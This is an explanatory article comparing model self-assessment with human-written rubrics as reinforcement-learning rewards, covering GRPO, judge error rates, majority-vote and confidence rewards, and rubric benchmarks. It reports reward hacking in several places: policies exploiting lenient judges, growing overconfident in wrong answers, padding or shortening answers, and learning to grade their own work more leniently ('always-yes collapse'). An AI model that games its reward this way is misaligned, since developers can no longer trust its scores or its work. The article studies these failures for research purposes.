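# Model self-assessment and human-written rubrics as reward signals: coverage, cost and depth of judgement

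## What are the two ways to score work that has no answer key?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The number is the reward signal, the model being trained is the policy, and each answer it produces during training is a rollout. If the model works as an agent, a rollout is a sequence of actions. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text to improve the models at mathematics, programming, conversation and professional work.

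A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but no program can do this for much valuable work. Developers then have two main sources of reward. In self-assessment, the policy or a copy of it grades the policy's rollouts. In rubric scoring, people write a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and a judge model checks each rollout against the list. Models can also write the rubrics, which is a common hybrid of the two.

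### From a score to a changed model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced the training procedure that much of the work on rubrics now uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Suppose the prompt is a request to write a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation. The policy writes several notes for the same transcript; in *DeepSeekMath* it wrote 64 answers per question. A scorer gives each one a reward r. The procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

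advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every word of that rollout somewhat more likely, and a negative one makes each word less likely. Other terms in the procedure limit how far a single update can move the policy.

If four notes receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update pushes the policy towards the two better notes and away from the two worse ones, most strongly for the best and worst notes.

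GRPO learns only from differences in score within the group. If all four notes had scored 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt, however good or bad the notes were. A scorer that cannot tell a decent note from an excellent one therefore cannot teach the policy to write excellent notes, even if its scores are accurate on average. GRPO also has no other measure of quality. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describes the procedure as amplifying whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

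### What a program can check

In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be very simple. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model puts its final answer in a box for a rule to check, and a compiler runs its code against test cases. However the model reasons, it ends with something that can be marked right or wrong. These checks can still reject correct answers. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares text may mark one of them wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

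A clinical note or a legal memo has no single final answer to check. Two competent lawyers can answer the same question with different structures, authorities and even conclusions, and both memos can be sound, so there is no reference text to match. A program can confirm that a cited case exists or that the note has a heading for medicines, but it can't tell whether the memo applies the case properly to the facts or whether the note omits a warning sign. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine, gives an example of an answer in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A search for "911" would pass this answer, but a physician might well fail it because the advice comes so late.

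Laboratories choose how to score training tasks by how easy the tasks are to verify. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, assigns logic, instruction following and code to rule-based checkers. For research reports, a model judge uses a rubric to mark each one as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying the specification. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and rubric-guided data with a model judge for the rest.

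### Where written standards came from

The older solution was to collect preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices and use its output as the reward. This typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and reading them doesn't reveal exactly what the reward model will favour. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human comparisons about harmlessness with a model's choices, guided by 16 short principles they wrote and used for every prompt. For each pair of answers, the model chose the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random. They trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 choices and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. In 2024, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used the model being trained as its own judge. From 2025,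 researchers moved to a separate rubric for each prompt, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Rubrics as Rewards* with model-written criteria. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, traces rubrics back much further, to educational assessment, where separate criteria were used to stop graders from letting an overall impression influence every mark.

### Three jobs, and who does them

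Grading involves three jobs: writing the standard, applying it to a rollout, and checking that the standard is sound. Discussions of "human" or "automatic" grading often fail to distinguish them. The surveys clearly separate the first two. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* divides the process into constructing a rubric and judging with it, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also treats combining the verdicts into a number as a separate step. Checking the standard gets less attention, but one method, *RubricArmor* (2026), looks for defects in a rubric and repairs them before training starts.

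Writing a rubric and judging against it are separate jobs, and doing one well does not make up for doing the other badly. If the author of a rubric for clinical notes forgot to penalise invented findings, even a flawless judge will let them through every time. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction between a judge's wrong verdicts and a badly specified rubric, since a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

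| Job | Pure self-assessment | Human-written rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Nobody, beyond a general instruction to grade; the standard stays implicit in the policy | People, often domain experts | A model, sometimes with a reference answer to work from |
| Applying it to a rollout | The policy or a copy of it | A judge model, usually separate from the policy | A judge model, separate or the policy itself |
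| Checking that it is sound | Nobody, unless developers bring in outside labels or tests | The authors or other experts, sometimes with a model's help | A model, human reviewers, or nobody |

The middle row matters most here, because humans almost never do the grading, even when they wrote the rubric. According to the comparison in *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and a single model, GPT-4.1, applies them. *ClinConsensus*, a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases with 75,000 physician-curated criteria, uses two models for grading. Both benchmarks are tests that are run only occasionally, and training needs far more grading. The experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used small models and short runs, but 300 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt still come to 153,600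 answers. Each has to be checked against a whole list of criteria, which is too much work for a panel of physicians.

Self-assessment and human-written rubrics differ mostly in who wrote the standard and whether the judge is independent of the policy. These can vary separately. A policy can grade itself against a physician's rubric, and a separate judge can work without a rubric and return a holistic judgement, one overall mark such as 7 out of 10. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rubric-guided data with the policy itself as the judge, and trains the model's judging and answering together.

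Independence matters because a judge that shares the policy's weights probably shares its errors. If the policy has learned a wrong dose, it is likely to write that dose and then approve it. If the author of a written criterion knows the correct dose and states it, the criterion can prevent that approval, whoever applies it.

### How a rubric becomes a number

Each criterion k in a rubric has a weight wₖ, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for a fault. The judge returns sₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the rollout and 0 if it does not. In the set-up of *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on training against rubrics, a single call to the judge returns all of these verdicts at once. The usual reward is then

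R = Σ wₖsₖ ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0)

The reward is the sum of the weights of all criteria that hold, including those that describe faults, divided by the total of the positive weights. *RAR^2* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the division makes rewards comparable between prompts with longer and shorter rubrics. Here is an invented rubric for the clinical note, with verdicts that produce the four rewards used above.

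| Criterion | Weight | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the suspected diagnosis and the findings behind it | +5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lists every current medicine with its dose | +3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Gives a follow-up plan with a date | +2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Reports an examination finding that is not in the transcript | −4 | no | no | no | yes |
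| Repeats the same information in several places | −1 | yes | no | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

Note D earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of a possible 10, hence 0.3.

Papers differ on how to treat the faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for each fault avoided and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all weights, here 15. Note D then scores 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53, which looks much more generous. The change makes no difference to GRPO, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards for a prompt alike and so leaves the advantages the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead clips rewards to between 0 and 1, which does have an effect. A note that meets no positive criterion and invents a finding would score −0.4, but clipping raises this to 0, the same as a blank page,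 and further faults don't lower it.

A weighted sum also lets high scores on some criteria make up for failing another. An otherwise perfect note with an invented finding would score 0.6 and beat Note C, which is thin but has no invented findings. This ranking follows from the weights, though whoever chose them may not have noticed.

### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

A judge gives a false positive when it passes an answer or criterion that should have failed, and a false negative when it fails one that should have passed. If a criterion describes a fault, the error that raises the policy's reward is missing the fault. Suppose Note C names the patient's medicines but omits the doses, and the judge credits the medicines criterion anyway. The note's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and its advantage from −0.45 to +0.55, so the policy becomes more likely to leave out doses instead of less likely.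 Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often make this mistake, passing a criterion with several parts when only some of them hold.

Error rates vary widely between judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared five judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical criteria, GPT-5 wrongly gave credit in 4.4% of all verdicts and wrongly refused it in 3.0%. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% and wrongly refused it in 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, wrongly gave credit in 37.1% but wrongly refused it in only 1.0%. Because these are shares of all verdicts, they are not directly comparable with the MATH-500 rates.

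Random scoring errors have a fairly predictable effect. If a wrong answer passes with probability p and a right answer fails with probability q, the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − p − q. With the MATH-500 figures, that gap is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. Learning is slower but still favors right answers. If the error instead depends on something the policy can produce at will, such as a list of medicines without doses, training rewards that feature each time it appears, and the policy produces it more and more often.

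This is one route to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better. An exploit is a poor answer that scores well under a rubric or checker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from cases where the policy gets around the task through a bug in its environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Written answers graded by rubric mostly fall under flawed scoring. Some researchers define reward hacking more narrowly. *RubricArmor* reserves the term for cases where the true objective gets worse as the reward rises, while *Rubric Dropout* looks for a policy that caters to its training judge, measuring the gap between that judge's scores and a stronger judge's.

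This problem has existed since written standards were first used. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training their model became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. They rewrote some of the principles to steer the feedback away from accusatory answers, and judged informally that the behaviour improved. This kind of change is a patch, meaning that it stops a known exploit from scoring well.

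## What happens when a model grades its own work during training?

Bai and colleagues could correct their principles because the principles were written down. A policy that grades its own work from a general instruction has no such text to correct, and a fault in its judgement stays in the reward until someone compares the grades with an outside measure. In this kind of training, test scores often rise for tens or hundreds of steps, in some runs as fast as with an answer key, and then fall while the reward keeps rising. How soon they fall depends on the task, the amount of training data and whether anything outside the policy anchors the grades.

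### How a policy produces its own reward

The simplest way to have a model grade its own work is to prompt it for a score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, a large open model of the time, write several answers to each prompt and then score each one out of five. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. They hoped that as the model got better at writing answers, it would also get better at scoring them, so the reward would improve during training.

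If a task ends in a short answer, voting can supply the reward instead. The policy solves the same problem several times. Solutions that reach the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so nobody has to know the right answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that voting needs answers that a program can extract and compare, which rules out clinical notes and legal memos.

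The policy's confidence can also serve as the reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible token. One version of the reward multiplies the probabilities of the tokens the policy chose. Another uses entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens, and the reward is higher when the spread is narrower. A third, self-certainty, measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

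Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, read the grade from a single probability. After the policy finishes an answer, it can still compute how likely any given token would be to come next. Yang and colleagues picked a token that the model never normally uses and trained the model to make it more likely after a correct answer. For their 7-billion-parameter models the score was

score = 0.1 × (log-probability of the unused token + 23)

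Before training, the token's log-probability is about −23 whatever the answer, which gives a score of 0. A score of 1 requires a log-probability of −13, or about two chances in a million, so even then the model almost never writes the token. Reading the score takes one extra token, while a written verdict might take hundreds. But this form of self-assessment still needs labels, because the score is trained to match the verdict of a conventional checker with an answer key.

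Developers can train one set of weights to both answer and grade, as with *DeepSeek-V4*, so that some updates reward good answers and others reward correct grades.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The main argument for self-assessment is that a model may recognise a good answer that it could not reliably write. Checking is clearly easier than solving for some tasks. For example, finding the integral of a function can be hard, but anyone can test a proposed one by computing a few values. If the model can check better than it can solve, its verdicts contain information that its answers lack, and training on those verdicts can improve the answers.

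He et al. tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles and prompted each to mark its own solutions right or wrong. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rewards that matched what an answer key would have given. It dipped at around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own grading, but then recovered and stayed above 0.5, and the true score rose throughout. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions started above 60% and passed 80%. The version without that training learned with one wording of the grading prompt but failed with another.

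Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, but a judge has to know that a warning sign matters to notice that a clinical note omits it. A policy that knew this would probably have included the sign in the note.

However, Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on the Chinese delivery company's 560-billion-parameter model, notes that advanced reasoning models often struggle to tell whether their own high-quality solutions are correct when they have no ground truth to compare them with. It also describes verification as comparatively easier than generation and says it typically earns higher rewards. Both can be true because a policy may solve a hard problem only one time in ten, while a yes-or-no verdict can be right half the time by luck, so a policy can earn more as a judge than as a solver and still judge poorly. Meituan therefore trained verification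 as a skill, turning this training on when progress in answering stalled and tying its influence to the quality of the answers. The report credits this with faster convergence but gives no figures.

*LaSeR* gives figures for how badly models judge themselves. Yang and colleagues measured how accurately each model judged its own correct and incorrect solutions, then took the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either is low. Random guessing would score 50. After ordinary GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.2. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B scored 38.8, down from 43.3 before training, although it had become slightly better at solving problems. With the last-token score, the two models reached 79.6 and 77.6, about level with a separate reward model ten times their size.

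A model can learn to grade its own mathematics, at least when its training labels come from an answer key. The method did less well on general reasoning questions, where a small judge model supplied the labels. There, the self-assessment score stayed between 65 and 70 during training, and mixing it into the reward made the policy worse.

Grading also gets harder as the policy improves, because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions at first, but only 17% when the solutions came from stronger models.

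### Rewarding agreement and confidence

Voting has produced some large gains on small sets of problems. Gupta and Joshi report that in the original study of the method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained on the competition questions without their answers.

This works even though the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions early in training, because 92% of the rewards were correct. When the policy's answers vary widely, few of them match a wrong majority answer, so most of the wrong solutions still get no reward. For example, if a wrong answer wins with two votes out of eight and the other six solutions are wrong in six different ways, two solutions get a reward they don't deserve, but the other six correctly get nothing.

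Training then removes the disagreement. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. He and colleagues show that the best response to a fixed vote is to raise p to

p* = p·e^(1/β) ÷ (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which is always larger than p. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority answer is correct. A real update moves only part of the way, but the next vote usually has the same winner, so p keeps growing towards 1. On one problem that they followed closely, the share of solutions with the majority answer rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. By then nearly every solution gets a reward of 1, and the rewards are right only if the original majority was right. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, the majority was wrong on about 26% of the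 problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in AIME 2024.

He et al. call this sharpening, and confidence rewards also produce it. When they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it initially preferred, whether or not it was correct.

Sharpening still helps for a while, because a model's most common answer is correct more often than its average answer. On a corpus of about 17,000 mathematics problems, He and colleagues found that training with a voting reward at first matched or beat training with the real answers on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy then fell while the voting reward kept rising. In one such run from this study, Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps,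 or roughly one pass through the corpus.

He et al. tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of solutions per problem across five kinds of self-generated reward. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings lasted until about step 1,000, or four passes through the data.

The confidence rewards had their own faults. Rewarding the product of token probabilities favours short answers, because each added token lowers the product, and the policy became terse. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict, and the policy padded its answers with it. Voting and self-certainty degraded more slowly.

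Training by vote stayed stable for all 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. Even when He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong, the model improved on two separate benchmarks. They suspect that a model can memorise a few answers, including wrong ones, without changing how it behaves in general. Consistent with this, the model drifted about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. On this evidence, voting is a reasonable way to adapt a model to a small set of questions, but not a replacement for an answer key in a long training run.

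How long a run lasts before collapsing also depends on the starting model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, whereas the base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test, requiring little compute, of how much a model would gain from training with known correct answers. The two were strongly correlated across seven models.

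Other groups have seen the same failure. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which a policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while its training reward rose. Average accuracy can also hide the damage. Across three models in another study, training by vote made the models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learn to solve only 0.7%, yet average accuracy held steady or improved. Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics and small models, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

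### Grading itself against a checklist

Written criteria describe good work, unlike a vote or a confidence score, so they might keep a model's grades of its own work accurate. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this at the AI company Cohere in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 56,339 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and compulsory keywords. They kept the program's results out of the reward, which let them use those results to check whether a judge's verdicts were correct.

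The reward was the share of criteria that the judge marked as met on a checklist, a rubric in which every criterion has the same weight. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote a checklist for each prompt before training, usually with five to eight yes-or-no questions. If a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", an answer that has four bullet points but otherwise complies earns 2/3. A holistic judgement would give it 0, and if every rollout in a group failed in some way, they would all score 0 and give GRPO no training signal.

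#### Less noise, but credit for failures

Averaging several verdicts reduces noise. The variance of a single yes-or-no verdict can be as high as 1/4, but the variance of the average of K verdicts with independent errors is at most 1/(4K). However, averaging also gives incomplete answers partial credit. If success means meeting every requirement, an answer that meets two out of three has failed and should receive no credit.

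Dash and colleagues measured both effects with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. When it judged whole answers, it passed 47.7% of the good ones and failed 66.2% of the bad ones. When it judged one criterion at a time, it passed 87.3% of the criteria that were met and failed 71.7% of those that were not. With these rates, their formulas give the following average squared errors for a prompt with three criteria, where the true reward is 1 for a complete answer and 0 for any other.

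| Criteria the answer really meets | Error of one holistic verdict | Error of the checklist average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The checklist is much better at recognising a complete answer and somewhat better at recognising a poor one, but worse at recognising a near miss. Splitting the prompt into more criteria would reduce the noise, but a near miss that still met two thirds of them would get the same unearned credit.

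In training, breaking the question into a checklist helped the weaker judge more. After 500 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the policy scored 84.2% with the checklist and 80.8% with holistic judgement on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements of the same kind. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, holistic judgement was slightly ahead, at 85.6% against 85.0% for the checklist.

Some of the holistic judge's apparent mistakes were also not really mistakes. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a prompt asks for two science fiction books and the answer is *1984* and *Brave New World*. The program counts two books and passes the answer. A judge that looks at the whole answer may reasonably object that these are political fiction, which a list of formal checks doesn't consider.

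#### Always-yes collapse

Dash and colleagues then removed the external judge and let the policy grade its own answers against the checklists. Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this failure "always-yes collapse". The policy starts approving almost every criterion for almost every answer, so bad answers get full marks and the reward no longer distinguishes between rollouts.

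One of the two proposed causes is that the writer and judge have correlated priors, meaning that they start with the same habits and blind spots. As a judge, the policy may most overrate the answers it produces most easily, and those are the answers it has to grade. Testing the judge beforehand on other people's answers could miss this entirely.

A related problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own writing above equally good writing by others. In GRPO, this bias does harm only when it varies within a group of rollouts, because a uniform bonus would raise every rollout's score equally. If the bonus is largest for the rollout with the policy's most habitual phrasing, training makes that phrasing more common whether or not it answers the prompt.

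The other cause is gradient coupling. With a separate judge, the policy can raise its reward only by changing its answers. With shared weights, the direction that raises the expected reward has two parts:

gradient = E[R · ∇ log π(y)] + E[∇R]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, R is the reward, and E is the average over the policy's answers. The first term makes well-graded answers more likely, and the second softens the grading of answers the policy already gives. The run without safeguards optimised both roles on the judge's own signal, which doesn't favour better answers over softer grades. Softer grades are probably easier to learn, since a general bias towards "yes" raises the reward on every prompt.

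#### The safeguards

Dash and colleagues added four safeguards:

- **Labelled examples.** The policy also trains as a judge on answers whose criteria have known verdicts. These tie the meaning of "satisfied" to something other than the policy's own opinion.
- **Replay.** Recent answers from the policy join the judge's training data, labelled by its own repeated verdicts. A criterion counts as met if at least 75% of the verdicts are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are. Anything in between stays out.
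- **Repeated votes.** The policy judges each criterion several times, and the reward uses the share of approvals, so one careless verdict matters less.
- **A penalty on approvals.** If an answer fails at least one criterion but the judge gave some "yes" votes, training pushes down the rate of "yes" on those criteria. Answers that pass everything are exempt, because a general penalty would also suppress deserved approvals.

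With labelled examples, three votes per criterion and a strong penalty, the policy reached 74.8% on IFEval after 100 steps. The score rose to 75.6% with the penalty weakened to a fifth of its strength, 76.3% with replay added, and 77.0% with eight votes instead of three.

The table shows these runs alongside others from the same paper. All started from the same model but ran for different numbers of steps. All except the one in the last row used checklists from DeepSeek-R1.

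| Source of the verdicts | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with all four safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A fixed copy of the initial policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| The program that checks the true requirements | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points, but training with an external judge produced a gain of 8.5 points or more, perhaps partly because it ran for twice as many steps. It's also unclear whether the safeguards would hold in a longer run, since the experiments with them stopped at step 100 and the 55.1% was measured at step 400. They also depend on labelled verdicts, a small amount of outside checking that pure self-assessment is supposed to do without.

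The fixed-copy row is the most informative. The fixed copy had the policy's blind spots, but training could not make its grading more lenient, and the policy neither improved nor collapsed in 200 steps. This suggests that shared blind spots are enough to prevent learning, while the sharp decline requires a judge that changes along with the policy. The conclusion is tentative because the two runs differ in length and confidence rewards have behaved differently. In one experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, the policy had learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer by about step 100, whereas a scorer that changed with the policy was not exploited during the full 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, the changing scorer collapsed as well.

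A good judge cannot make up for a weak checklist either. When the initial policy wrote the checklists and GPT-OSS-20B applied them, the score after 200 steps was 75.1%, barely above the starting score. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was 81.0%.

### Why extra judges of the same kind add little

If one judge is unreliable, the natural remedy is to ask several and average. This works well when their errors are independent. If instead any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, and a single verdict has variance σ², the variance of the average of K verdicts is

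σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ K)

Adding judges shrinks only the second part, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Equivalently, K correlated judges reduce variance only as much as K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones would.

The correlations seem high even between models from different developers. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which a panel of 100 judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones. In Kohli's study, smarter ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another group had more success by modelling judges' shared biases, but neither group tried its method in reinforcement learning.

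Using copies of the policy as judges should be worse still. Asking the same model eight times averages out the chance variation between its verdicts, which may be why Dash and colleagues gained 0.7 points by going from three votes to eight, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Checklists have a similar weakness, because a judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong together. Using K criteria then reduces noise by less than the 1/K factor expected from independent errors.

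When majority vote determines the reward, adding votes can harm training. He et al. found that training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it completed a full pass through the data without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so the policy converges on that answer sooner, even when it is wrong.

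## Do people write better standards than models do?

Dash and colleagues trained a policy that learned less from checklists it wrote itself than from those a larger model wrote, whichever outside judge applied them. A person might have written better checklists still. When judges compare answer pairs chosen to be difficult, they pick the right answer far more often with human-written criteria than with criteria they write themselves. The advantage is smaller, and sometimes absent, when the criteria are used as feedback on a draft. Experts also often disagree about what the standard should be for judging research ideas.

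### A test that changes only the rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled *RubricBench*, a set of 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which answer people preferred. They took the pairs from existing preference datasets and kept those likely to mislead a careless judge. Some requests have unstated requirements. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes. In other pairs, the worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Others require the judge to check the reasoning, since an answer can reach a correct conclusion through faulty steps.

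Human annotators then wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each request, usually four to six. They saw only the request, so they could not tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. Two people worked on each request independently, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria they agreed on and removed subjective or inessential ones.

In the main experiment, each judge model compared the answers under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. Everything else stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the answer people preferred; guessing would score 50%.

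| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the two rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

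Gemini-3-Pro gained 3.1 points from its own rubric and 25.2 from the human one. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubric, but it started well below chance, presumably because it so often chose the worse answer when that answer looked more impressive. Writing out criteria seems to prevent some of these mistakes without supplying the knowledge of what matters. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge in the table, did better with a human rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own, so on these pairs the right criteria mattered more than a strong judge.

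The gap was widest on safety, which makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in 25.3% of them with its own rubric and 91.3% with the human one, and DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 31.3% to 95.0%. The human rubrics specify when an answer should refuse. Models often leave this out of their rubrics for harmful requests, so the answer that complies can meet more of the criteria, and a policy trained against such a rubric would learn to comply.

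### Why longer lists did not help

Zhang and colleagues had models write more criteria or revise their lists, which might have turned up the missing ones, but neither improved accuracy much. With 32 sampled rubrics instead of four, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 58.0% to 58.2%.

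Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% when given two human-written criteria picked at random from the full list, and 85.3% when given eight. Its score with two human criteria was about 17 points higher than with its own complete rubric, even though OpenRubric, the method that produced the best results with self-written rubrics, writes 15 criteria per request on average.

Comparing the human and model rubrics helps explain this. Across five methods of generating rubrics, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. OpenRubric produced roughly four criteria per request that matched the human list and eleven that didn't, and it missed about half of the human list. If every criterion counts equally, the eleven unmatched criteria can easily outweigh the four that match.

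Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong a word. It would include sensible criteria that neither annotator thought of or that the senior reviewer had removed. Two people would also write different lists for the same request, so we need to know how much of one annotator's list another would recover before we can interpret the recall figures fairly.

Ratings of individual criteria show a smaller difference. On a five-point scale of how necessary a criterion is to the request, 17.9% of model-written criteria got the lowest mark, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones. Strict but unnecessary criteria made up 13.7% of the models' lists and 8.4% of the people's. The averages were close, at 3.68 for models and 3.83 for people. Most model-written criteria are therefore reasonable individually, but the lists tend to lack the one or two that determine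 the judgement.

This would also explain why resampling fails, since a model that misses a requirement in one draft will probably miss it in the next, just as copies of a judge repeat its mistakes. CheckEval, the method with the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people selected, so even a little human guidance may help a model identify the right requirements.

### How a rubric reverses the right verdict

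One request in *RubricBench* is for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases". SQL is the standard language for relational databases, while MongoDB stores data as documents and has its own way of querying them. SQL has so many operations and dialects that no short program could translate them all. An experienced programmer would see this at once, even though it isn't stated in the request.

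| | Human rubric | Model-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Admits that covering "all cases" is unrealistic; defines which queries it supports and which it excludes; implements the supported ones | Uses particular tools, such as the JSqlParser library; follows a particular design pattern; covers all cases |
| Answer A: a partial converter that claims to handle everything | Reject, because the claim is misleading | Accept, because it passes the implementation checks |
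| Answer B: explains the problem and provides code for a limited set of queries | Accept | Reject, because it is incomplete |

The model's rubric made "all the cases" a literal requirement and added demands about libraries and code structure that the user never made. A judge could apply every item faithfully and still choose the wrong answer. A policy trained with this rubric as the reward would learn to claim that its answers cover every case when they don't.

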